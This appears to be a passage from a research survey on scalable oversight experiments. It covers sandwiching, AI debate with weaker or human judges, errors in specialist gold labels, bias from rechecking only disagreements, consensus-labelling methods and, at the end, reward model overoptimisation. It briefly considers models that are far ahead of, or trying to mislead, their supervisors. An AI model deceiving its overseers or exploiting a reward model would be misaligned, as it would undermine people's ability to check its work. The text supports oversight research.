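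The scores exclude one participant from each group of five. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model. Sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model, so neither was suitable, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on a real oversight task. They seem to have learned little from this, as their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

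### Knowing when to defer

People working with a model can score higher than either would alone, even if they don't supervise the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to some of the MMLU questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they will score about 76% (43 + 33), close to the participants' 75.4%.

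This match may be partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer and that the model does equally well on the ones they can't. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of the same strategy in the data. On MMLU, participants who went beyond one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the real score, so deference probably doesn't explain everything there.

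The strategy fails once the model has all the knowledge the person has. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered one two-choice question on each subject, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The experimenters had arranged for its initial answer to be right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

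Participants' accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71% with the model's help, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This half scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the arguments helped specifically on questions the model had got wrong. Sandwiching experiments should report the score from copying the model's answers alongside the unaided score, because a protocol that doesn't beat the copying score has not shown that the judge can catch the model's mistakes.

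### How GPQA built specialist labels

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, built partly for scalable oversight experiments. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field wrote the questions and answers. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field also tried, spending over half an hour per question on average with free access to web search.

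The specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The strongest model that Rein and colleagues tested, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. In 2023 the model therefore fell between the two groups, as sandwiching requires, but only 5 points above the outsiders.

The gold label is the question writer's answer, so the 65% figure is the rate at which two specialists agree. If writers and checkers were equally accurate, made independent mistakes and spread their wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options, each would be right about 80% of the time. Writers have probably thought longer about their own questions, so they may be right more often than that and checkers less often.

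Rein and colleagues also report 74% agreement when they don't count disagreements in which the specialist, looking back, identified a clear mistake of their own. Under the same assumptions, this would put each specialist's accuracy at about 86%. The correction is sensible, since a slip in arithmetic doesn't show that a label is doubtful, but it can only raise the figure. Specialists who picked the writer's answer by a lucky guess, or through the same mistake as the writer, still count as agreeing. A specialist who has just read a colleague's worked explanation may also concede a mistake too easily.

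### A weaker model in the judge's seat

Sandwiching with people is slow. Each question can take a participant tens of minutes, and setting up a study usually takes weeks. Artificial sandwiching replaces the non-expert with a weaker AI model, so a trial takes only hours.

The replacement creates a problem if the two models differ only in ability, because the weaker one should then always ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it. Debate partly avoids this because the experimenter tells one of the strong models to argue for the wrong answer.

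Kenton and colleagues used artificial sandwiching for their nine tasks. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and four models took turns as judge. Only the debaters saw the article in the reading tasks, while the debaters and the judge had the same information in the closed tasks, which included GPQA and MMLU. One other task used images. Kenton and colleagues reduced every question to two options, the right answer and a random wrong one.

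The results on closed tasks depended on the judge:

| Judge on closed tasks | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Pro 1.5's results are not very informative because no debater was stronger than it. The results for the remaining judges, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0, suggest that debate helps a little or not at all. This reading is plausible, but choosing which judges count after seeing the scores makes it easy to reach the preferred answer. It would be better to set the required gap in unaided accuracy between judge and debater before the experiment.

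Gemma was also the only judge that debate did not help on the reading tasks. All four judges did best on those tasks when they could read the article. The article stands in for the expert in this setup, and debate conveyed only some of its information.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a version in which the strong model picks its own side, as it would in real use. The model picked the right answer on 84% of the closed questions. When it argued alone as a consultant, it persuaded the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When it had to defend its answer against an opponent, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of the right ones.

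### Whether models can stand in for people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both people and AI models as debate judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote 100 pairs of specific statements about them, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. The experimenters balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

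People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop within the range of chance. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after the debate, which was not quite a significant drop, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%.

Models that start at 85% are hardly non-experts. Carro and colleagues tried to make them ignorant by writing a false general belief into their instructions. Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. But a model instructed this way may know the truth and be following its instructions, so it may not respond to a good argument the way a person with a false belief can.

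A laboratory that tested only models on these topics would have concluded that debate is useless or slightly harmful, whereas debate appeared to help the human judges. The human result rests on one judgment per person and roughly a hundred people per condition, so it needs repeating. Still, it is consistent with the gain that Rahman and colleagues saw among human judges of COVID-19 claims. Artificial sandwiching seems useful for finding bugs and ruling out hopeless protocols, but a poor basis for claims about human supervisors.

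### Specialists who mark the finished work

All of these experiments cover specialist subjects, but their labels exist before the judge begins, and no specialist evaluates the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is closer to Cotra's design. Its non-expert has a software product in mind but cannot fully specify it or check the model's work. The non-expert steers the model towards a finished document, and an expert who took no part in producing it then evaluates how well it matches what the non-expert wanted.

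Experts can assess open-ended work that no answer key can cover, but every new output needs a new verdict. To compare three protocols on 50 multiple-choice questions, an experimenter needs 50 labels. If each protocol instead produces 50 documents, the comparison needs 150 expert evaluations, and each protocol added later needs another 50. The experts should also not know which protocol produced which document, since they may expect one to do better.

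Finding the right expert is difficult too. A cardiologist, for example, may only be able to rule out a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy from partial labels of this kind.

### When the specialists are wrong

Sandwiching assumes that the specialists are better than the model, and the experiment's own scores can't show if this is false. Specialists who supply the labels score 100% against them by definition. A model that is better than the specialists loses a point each time it correctly disagrees with them, so it will appear slightly worse than they are.

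Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. They asked for questions related to current research, with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Many contributors changed the parameters in a calculation they had already published. One problem adapts a five-dimensional calculation about black holes to four dimensions, and a co-author of the original work took about a day to solve it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer.

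OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and calculation tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems at a total cost of about $116. At first it seemed to have missed several more, but when Chandra and colleagues examined these cases and consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answers all matched the corrected solutions. No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for the equation behind a given curve and, by Chandra and colleagues' account, involves some play on the terms in the question.

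On these problems the model ranks above the specialists, so a sandwiching experiment that used their original solutions as labels would have penalised judges for accepting Astra's correct answers. Physicists could resolve these disagreements by redoing the calculations. When a model and a specialist disagree about which research proposal is better, there is no calculation to redo, and the specialist might revise the label only because the model argues well.

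Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in existing datasets in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere audited text questions from six physics benchmarks and traced each apparent error by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its source. Two of the benchmarks lacked available verdicts from the original graders.

| Benchmark | Questions audited | Faulty question or reference answer | Faulty grading | Model wrong |
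|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 the model failed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 the model failed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 the model failed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 the model failed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56, regardless of the model's answer | 21 | – | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, regardless of the model's answer | 30 | – | 2 |

Some of the grading was clearly wrong. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The automatic grader gave no credit for the model's answer, P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

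Faulty questions are harder to spot. CritPt, whose questions come from experts, includes one about the lowest energy of a magnetic system. The question doesn't specify which of two standard conventions it uses, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The author presumably had one in mind and didn't notice the omission. Specialists writing for other specialists often leave things out, and a judge who makes a different assumption will lose a point for a correct answer.

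Experimenters who want the specialists to be more capable than the model can use an older or weaker model, since sandwiching doesn't require the newest one. They can check the ranking by comparing the model with a specialist who didn't help produce the gold labels. If the model matches the labels more often than that specialist does, it probably either is more capable or has learned to imitate the labellers.

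Cotra anticipated that models would eventually surpass every available expert. She argued that protocols that let less capable people match more capable ones, across several subjects and skill levels, would probably not stop working as soon as a model passed the best human. Her argument is reasonable for a model slightly better than the specialists, but much weaker for one that is far ahead of them or trying to mislead its supervisors.

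### The bias from rechecking only disagreements

The model's disagreements with the specialists revealed the specialists' errors in *TheoPhysEval*. Sending only these cases back to the specialists biases the score because, like Cooper's recheck of her own ratings, it misses the mistakes that both sides share.

Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers. The specialists' labels are right on 90, the model is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent. The experimenter then rechecks every question where the two disagree and gets each one right.

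| Label | Model | Questions | Model's score before the recheck | Model's score after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 82 |

The model's true accuracy is 80%, so the recheck changed its score from 6 points too low to 2 points too high. The recheck restored 8 points for correct answers that had been marked wrong, but it did not remove 2 points for wrong answers that had been marked right.

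In this example the recheck still brought the score closer to the truth. But the remaining error always inflates the model's score, and its size depends on how many mistakes the model shares with the specialists, which the recheck can't detect. If the model had made all 10 of the specialists' mistakes as well as 10 of its own, it would score 90% both before and after the recheck, while its true accuracy would be 80%.

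The answer format also affects how often the model and the label agree on a wrong answer. If the questions had four options and mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, this would happen only about 0.7 times in 100, and the rechecked score would be 80.7%. With a numerical answer that nobody could guess, two independent mistakes would almost never coincide. *TheoPhysEval* has answers of this kind, so its 49 out of 50 is probably close to the truth unless Astra and a specialist made the same mistake, such as relying on the same flawed formula. When the task is to choose between two research proposals, any two mistakes on the same pair coincide.

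Rechecking only the labels that one judge disagrees with distorts comparisons between judges more than it distorts that judge's own score. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and 10% of the labels are wrong. An unaided judge and a judge who reads a debate are each right 80% of the time, and the mistakes of the judges and the labels are independent. If the experimenter rechecks and corrects only the labels that the assisted judge disagreed with, the assisted judge scores 82% against the corrected labels and the unaided judge scores 78.8%. Debate then appears to help by about 3 points, although it did nothing. If the experimenter forgets to rescore the unaided judge, its score stays at the original 74%, and the apparent gain grows to 8 points.

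Something like this may have happened in the audit by Ansari and colleagues. On HLE-Physics they checked only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and dropped the 86 faulty ones. Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were almost level before the audit, at 47.3% and 47.0%, but afterwards Sol led by 78.7% to 75.7%. Sol may be better, but removing faulty questions that one model failed, while keeping any faulty ones it passed, would also produce a lead. The large rise in scores is better supported, because the auditors checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark regardless of the model's answers, and Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

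Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. In discrepancy analysis, they run a new test and an imperfect older one on the same patients, then use a third test to settle only the cases where the first two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts generally advise against this method because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives discrepant testing as an example of a source of bias. Where no true gold standard exists, it favors the term "agreement" with the older test, and experimenters who rely on specialist labels could do the same.

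The experimenter can fix this by also having specialists recheck a random sample of the questions where the model agrees with the label. With 1,000 questions and the same error rates, the model disagrees with the labels on 260 and agrees on 740. The specialists recheck all 260 disagreements, find the model right on 80 of them, and then recheck 200 of the agreements. About 5 of those 200 shared answers, or 2.5%, will be wrong. At that rate, about 721 of the 740 agreements are correct, and adding the 80 gives an estimated accuracy of 80.1%. Sampling the agreements adds a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the specialists recheck 460 questions instead of 1,000.

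With only 100 questions, there would be 74 agreements, 2 of them wrong, and a random sample of 20 agreements would miss both errors more than half the time. It is simpler to recheck everything.

Whoever rechecks the labels should receive the agreements and disagreements mixed together, without the model's answers. A specialist who gets back only disputed questions knows that an AI model disagreed with every label. After results like Astra's, that is a strong hint to change the labels.

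## Consensus labels for contested and value-laden questions

Nobody can settle whether a chatbot's answer is offensive, or which of two posters looks better, by redoing a calculation. When people disagree about such questions, experimenters usually ask several people and combine their judgments into a consensus label.

### Turning several verdicts into one

Majority vote gives every rater the same weight, however good or careless they are. Many projects prefer adjudication, in which two experts label each item and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the two experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right answer for 64% of items, agree on the wrong one for 4%, and disagree on 32%. If the senior expert is right on 90% of the disputed items, 92.8% of the final labels are right, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote of three experts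 like the first two. Adjudication also needs fewer verdicts, about 2.3 per item instead of three. But the senior expert never sees the 4% of items that both experts got wrong, and the label on every disputed item is one person's opinion.

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each rater is and weight the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without an answer key. Their method alternates between using the current estimates of the raters' reliability to calculate how probable each answer is on each item, and using those probabilities to estimate the raters' reliability again.

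Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo compare the same 100 pairs of proposals, in random order so that neither position is more likely to hold the better one. To keep the arithmetic short, give each rater a single accuracy. (The full model has a separate error rate for each true answer, which allows for someone who approves too readily.)

| Verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 |
| Ann disagrees with Ben and Cleo | 13 |
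| Ben disagrees with Ann and Cleo | 21 |
| Cleo disagrees with Ann and Ben | 21 |

If the majority is first treated as correct, Ann is right on 87 of the 100 pairs, and Ben and Cleo on 79 each. On the 13 pairs where Ann stands alone, the chance that she is right and the other two are wrong is proportional to 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.038. The chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.081, so Ann has a 32% chance of being right. The same calculation gives Ben or Cleo a 13% chance when either stands alone, and a unanimous verdict a 99% chance.

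These probabilities give new accuracy estimates. Ann is expected to be right on 99% of the 45 unanimous pairs, 32% of her 13 lone pairs and 87% of the other 42, or about 85 pairs in all. Ben and Cleo drop to about 74 each. The estimated chance that Ann's lone verdicts are right rises with each repetition and passes 50% in the seventh round. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and the accuracy estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ann and 70% for each of the others.

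The final labels match Ann's on all 13 pairs where she disagreed with both Ben and Cleo. If the model's assumptions hold, about 90% of the final labels are right, compared with 86.8% for the majority vote. The evidence for Ann is that she agrees with Ben on 66 pairs and with Cleo on 66, while Ben and Cleo agree on only 58.

How much Dawid-Skene improves on majority vote depends on the raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that Dawid-Skene labels were six to seven points more accurate in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, but only about three points more accurate when none of the simulated raters was hostile. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) prefers majority vote, citing earlier studies in which it did better with 10 to 20 fairly good raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation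 for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when raters make different kinds of mistakes.

On questions of value, it matters that the model fits Ann's 100 pairs equally well if Ann is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo 70%, or if every label is reversed and they are right 10% and 30% of the time. The procedure avoids the reversed solution only because it starts from the majority vote, which builds in the assumption that most raters are better than chance.

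The model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose three of five raters always prefer safe projects, two always prefer long shots, and these preferences conflict on half of the pairs. Starting from the majority vote, the model assigns probability 1 to every label and estimates an accuracy of 100% for the three and 50% for the two. The two dissenters may have thought hard about the question, but their estimated accuracy is the same as that of raters who guess at random.

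### Testing whether a consensus exists

Five people answering at random will always produce a majority, so experimenters need evidence that their raters share a standard before using the majority as a gold label. The designers' dataset (also called *TASTE*, like the safety benchmark) includes useful tests of this. Two groups of five professional designers judged images from four AI generators on nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography. For each criterion, one of the groups ranked the four images for each of 80 prompts.

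Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. Four images make six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two designers order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by six. Designers who differ on only one pair have a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Random rankings have an average tau of zero. The designers' average tau ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the image contained the text the prompt asked for. The average over all nine criteria was about 0.15, so two designers ordered a pair the same way about 58% of the time. By the earlier bound, the best possible judge could match one designer's verdict between 58% and 69% of the time.

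The majority-vote probability is the share of the five designers who chose the more popular option in each comparison. The table compares the designers' splits with those of five people choosing at random.

| Split | Random raters | Designers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 6.3% | 17.3% |
| 4–1 | 31.3% | 36.1% |
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 46.6% |
| Average share on the larger side | 68.8% | 74.1% |

The designers were unanimous nearly three times as often as expected by chance, but they split 3–2 on almost half of the comparisons. The paper's summary mistakenly gives the average for random raters as 62.5%, which is the chance of a 3–2 split. This error makes the designers look about twice as far above chance as they are. It doesn't affect the significance tests, which use the full distribution of splits.

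The remaining test checks for cycles. If one rater ranks three images A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group has no favourite, although each person's ranking is consistent. If raters ranked at random, about 21% of prompts would contain a cycle. Among the designers, the figure ranged from 6% to 15% and was significantly below 21% on four of the nine criteria.

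The paper concludes that the designers share a weak common taste and do not belong to rival camps. The cycle test cannot rule out rival camps, because if three designers had one taste and two had another, the majority would always follow the three and no cycle would appear. The many 4–1 splits do rule out perfectly uniform camps of three and two, which could only split 5–0 or 3–2, but camps with some individual variation remain possible. In each group, one designer disagreed with colleagues much more than the others did, on nearly every criterion. The paper suggests giving such designers less weight or asking for a second round of verdicts. That makes sense if they were careless, but if they have unusual taste, it would make the consensus look stronger than it is.

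### Why labellers should not be judges

Anyone who helps make a label is more likely to match it, which can bias an oversight experiment in either direction. Suppose the judge is one of three labellers, all of whom are guessing. The judge's original verdict matches the labels on 75% of items. The judge then reads a debate, learns nothing, guesses again and matches 50%, so debate appears to have lowered agreement with the labels by 25 points. If the panel had instead read the debates before voting, the debates would have influenced both the labels and the judge, and the protocol would look better than it is.

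The same effect hides bad raters. In the retail simulations with three votes per item, even hostile raters ended up with nearly the maximum weight, plausibly because each vote made up a third of the consensus that the experimenters scored it against.

The designers' dataset contains a subtler case. The paper gives 74.1% as the accuracy of a single designer in predicting the majority of the other four, and treats this as the limit for an AI model trained on the data. But that figure counts the designer's own vote. When the designers split 3–2, each of the three on the winning side sees the other four tied, and each of the two on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority. Counting ties as half, a designer is right 30% of the time on these pairs, not 60%. Over all pairs, the held-out figure is about 60%. The best model trained on the dataset matched the panel 61.1% of the time, so the 13-point gap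 that the paper reports between model and designer all but disappears. (The comparison is rough, because the paper scored the model against all five designers.)

### A debate about disputed public claims

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues kept labellers and judges separate. Its labels came from the *Check-COVID* dataset, for which Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) employed eight graduate students, half in language technology and half in life sciences. The students worked from news articles that cited scientific papers. A student took a claim from a paragraph of an article or wrote one based on it, wrote a second claim that contradicted the first, and marked which of the two the cited paper's abstract supported.

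The labels were settled by review rather than by vote. A reviewer sent each annotation back until it met the requirements, annotators who had been approved reviewed one another's work, and Wang and colleagues proofread everything. They report no agreement rate because the students wrote different claims, which left nothing to compare. Each label therefore means that a trained student and several reviewers read one abstract as supporting or contradicting the claim. It reflects scientific consensus only to the extent that the abstract is typical of the research.

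Writing false claims by negating true ones also left a clue. The students were supposed to avoid words like "not", but 32% of their false claims contained "not" or "no", against 10% of their true ones. Someone who knew nothing about COVID-19 could have judged about 59% of the claims correctly by calling a claim false if it contained either word and true otherwise. Rahman and colleagues screened out claims with stylistic giveaways, first with GPT-4o and then by hand, leaving 121.

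To find judges, they surveyed 650 people online and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The AI models could cite both reliable articles and misinformation, but the judges couldn't look at the sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

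| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. They emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most, beating consultancy by 15.2 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among sceptics. This difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

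The comparison between the two protocols is flawed because the debate judges were more careful than average and had already practised the task. All 68 people took part in the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than in the consultancy sessions (63.2% against 61.4%), but careful people may also learn more from an argument. The seven-point rise within the debate sessions is better evidence, although it applies to careful judges.

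The experiment also used GPT-4o as a judge, with instructions to adopt each participant's background and beliefs. These AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But they agreed with the verdicts of the participants they were imitating on only 66% of debates, compared with 68% for GPT-4o without the personas.

The two groups of judges started at almost the same level, which suggests that their general views on the pandemic had little effect on how they judged claims such as whether men have more antibodies than women after exposure. The pandemic divides people, but these claims are factual. The result supports the view that debate brings people from both groups closer to the published research. It provides little evidence on whether debate would help with a question such as whether masks should be compulsory, because research abstracts can't settle that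 question.

### Noise or legitimate variation

Dawid-Skene and adjudication both treat disagreement as noise around a right answer. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 on how people label data, call this the "consensus trap" and argue that disagreement carries information about the people and the task.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, make the most sweeping version of the case. They asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed a treatment relation. People disagreed about a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't state this outright. The disagreement showed that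 the sentence was vague, which a single label would have hidden. Aroyo and Welty add that detailed guidelines can remove disagreement without improving quality, by forcing people to give answers they don't believe.

From this they conclude that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to agreement. Their evidence is about what sentences mean, and there is plausibly nothing more to know about that than how readers interpret them. It doesn't carry over to questions like whether the luminiferous aether exists, on which physicists once agreed and were wrong. Even Aroyo and Welty treat some disagreement as noise. They compare each worker's answers with those of the rest of the crowd, and mark as low quality anyone who consistently disagrees with both the crowd and every other individual.

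Plank takes a more moderate position and accepts that some disagreement is error. Telling error from legitimate variation remains an open problem. It matters for gold labels because discarding errors improves them, but if legitimate variation is discarded, the labels only reflect a narrower range of judgments.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's exact scores and found some experts much harder to imitate than others. Giving the model an expert's own stated criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts can apply different but reasonable standards, so there may be no single expert standard.

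Lin and colleagues' evidence is also compatible with noise, since erratic scoring is hard to imitate too. When they asked experts to rescore some proposals after three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. They interpret this as judgment changing over time. But if an expert's scores change that much without any new information, some of the disagreement between experts is probably inconsistency. The figures are all multiples of one eighth, so the number of rescored cases may have been very small.

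Whether a consensus label works as a gold label can vary by item. The safety researchers who compared proposals disagreed partly about facts and partly about how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty. When experts differ only in how they weigh these qualities, a majority vote shows only which view is more common on the panel.

### Keeping the distribution or naming a jury

One alternative to a single label is to keep the whole distribution of answers. If six of ten experts prefer proposal X, the gold label becomes "60% X" and the judge states a probability instead of a choice. Plank lists several ways to score this, including cross-entropy, where lower is better. For a two-way choice, cross-entropy is −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)], where q is the share of experts who prefer X and p is the judge's probability for X.

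With q = 0.6, a judge who says 60% has a cross-entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for a judge who says 50% and 1.23 for one who says 95%. A majority label would count both the 60% and 95% judges as correct. Scoring against the distribution would therefore detect when a debate made judges overconfident about questions that divide experts.

Labelling an item with a distribution of answers takes more raters than giving it a single label. If 60% of all experts prefer X, a panel of five will split 3–2 in favour of X only about a third of the time. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers stabilised at about 15 to 20 people per sentence. At 15 experts per item, a benchmark of 92 pairs would take 1,380 verdicts.

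Another option is to specify whose verdict counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person building a system allocate seats on a jury to people with chosen characteristics. If the question is whether a comment is offensive to disabled people, half of the seats might go to disabled people. A model trained on individual labellers' past answers predicts how each juror would vote. The system repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports a typical outcome. Somebody still has to choose the composition, but the choice is explicit, so others can criticise it. Because the verdicts are predictions, an experimenter who used them as gold labels would need to check a sample against real jurors.

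### How the choice of panel can reverse a result

In the earlier example, 60% of experts prefer safe projects, 40% prefer long shots, and the two camps disagree on 50 of 100 pairs. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the uncontested pairs with or without debate. On the contested pairs, suppose the judge sides with the safe camp 50% of the time without debate and 70% of the time with it.

| Panel of five | Judge alone | After debate |
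|---|---|---|
| Three prefer safe projects, two prefer long shots | 65% | 75% |
| Two prefer safe projects, three prefer long shots | 65% | 55% |

The judge gives the same answers in both rows. If the experimenter recruits five experts at random from this pool, the long-shot camp will be the majority about 32% of the time, and the experimenter would then report that debate does harm.

When a panel is small, changing one annotator can reverse a ranking. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a benchmark on which three annotators rated the emotional writing of eight AI systems. Dropping one annotator changed the top-ranked system in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one panel and last with another. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, which was about the same as the gap between the best and worst systems, while another was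 nearly indifferent to emojis.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared larger groups, using a dataset in which two ordinary online workers and two screened experts judged the same pairs of AI answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed and both workers agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six AI models in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out.

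Jha warns against taking comfort from this. Switching between the experts and the ordinary workers typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, and two models less than about four points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks. Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that the switch would change a ranking of ten models. An experiment that compares several oversight protocols a few points apart runs a similar risk. Three AI judges also agreed with the ordinary workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so an AI judge's measured accuracy depends partly on which group supplies the labels.

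### What a majority can justify

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons developers might follow annotators' verdicts when training a model. The annotators may stand in for the developers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide, as representatives of the people the decision affects.

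The right panel depends on the reason for using consensus labels. Annotators who stand in for the developers should think like them, and the developers can overrule them at any time. Evidence about facts should come from experts. Evidence about a community's beliefs should come from a representative sample and be reported as a percentage instead of a majority verdict. A panel with the authority to settle a question should also be a representative sample, and the developers should probably agree to follow its decision. Coyne points out that high agreement is a sign of quality only when annotators are tracking the developers' view or a fact. There is no reason to expect high agreement in a poll or a vote.

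A majority is good evidence of a fact when the voters are better than chance and reasonably independent. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right 84% of the time if each voter is right 55% of the time, but 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. Yet two voters agree equally often in both cases, just as Ann, Ben and Cleo's verdicts fit the model equally well with every label reversed. On a factual question, the experimenter can find out which case applies by testing the voters on similar questions with known answers. There is no such test for a value judgment, and people have often agreed on moral views that later generations rejected, such as the acceptance of slavery.

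A vote can still be a fair way to decide what to do, and the losing side may have good reason to accept the outcome without thinking it correct, but that depends on who voted. The ten researchers behind the safety benchmark came from two connected institutions. Their verdicts may be good evidence about which research proposals are promising, but the researchers have no authority to decide, for instance, how much risk from AI the public should accept.

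## Synthetic preferences and planted errors

Experimenters can avoid arguments about whose verdict counts by fixing the right answer in advance. They can put a bug into a working program, so that they know where it is, or have an AI model play the human supervisor and ask it to score any answer as often as they like. Labels made this way match their target exactly, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%. But the target is artificial, and experimenters have to show separately that it resembles human judgment or the mistakes AI systems really make.

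### A reward model in place of the human

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually have people choose the better of two answers, many times, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, without a person judging every one. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, too much training can make the answers worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

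Measuring reward model overoptimisation takes more human comparisons than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which always preferred the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for them.

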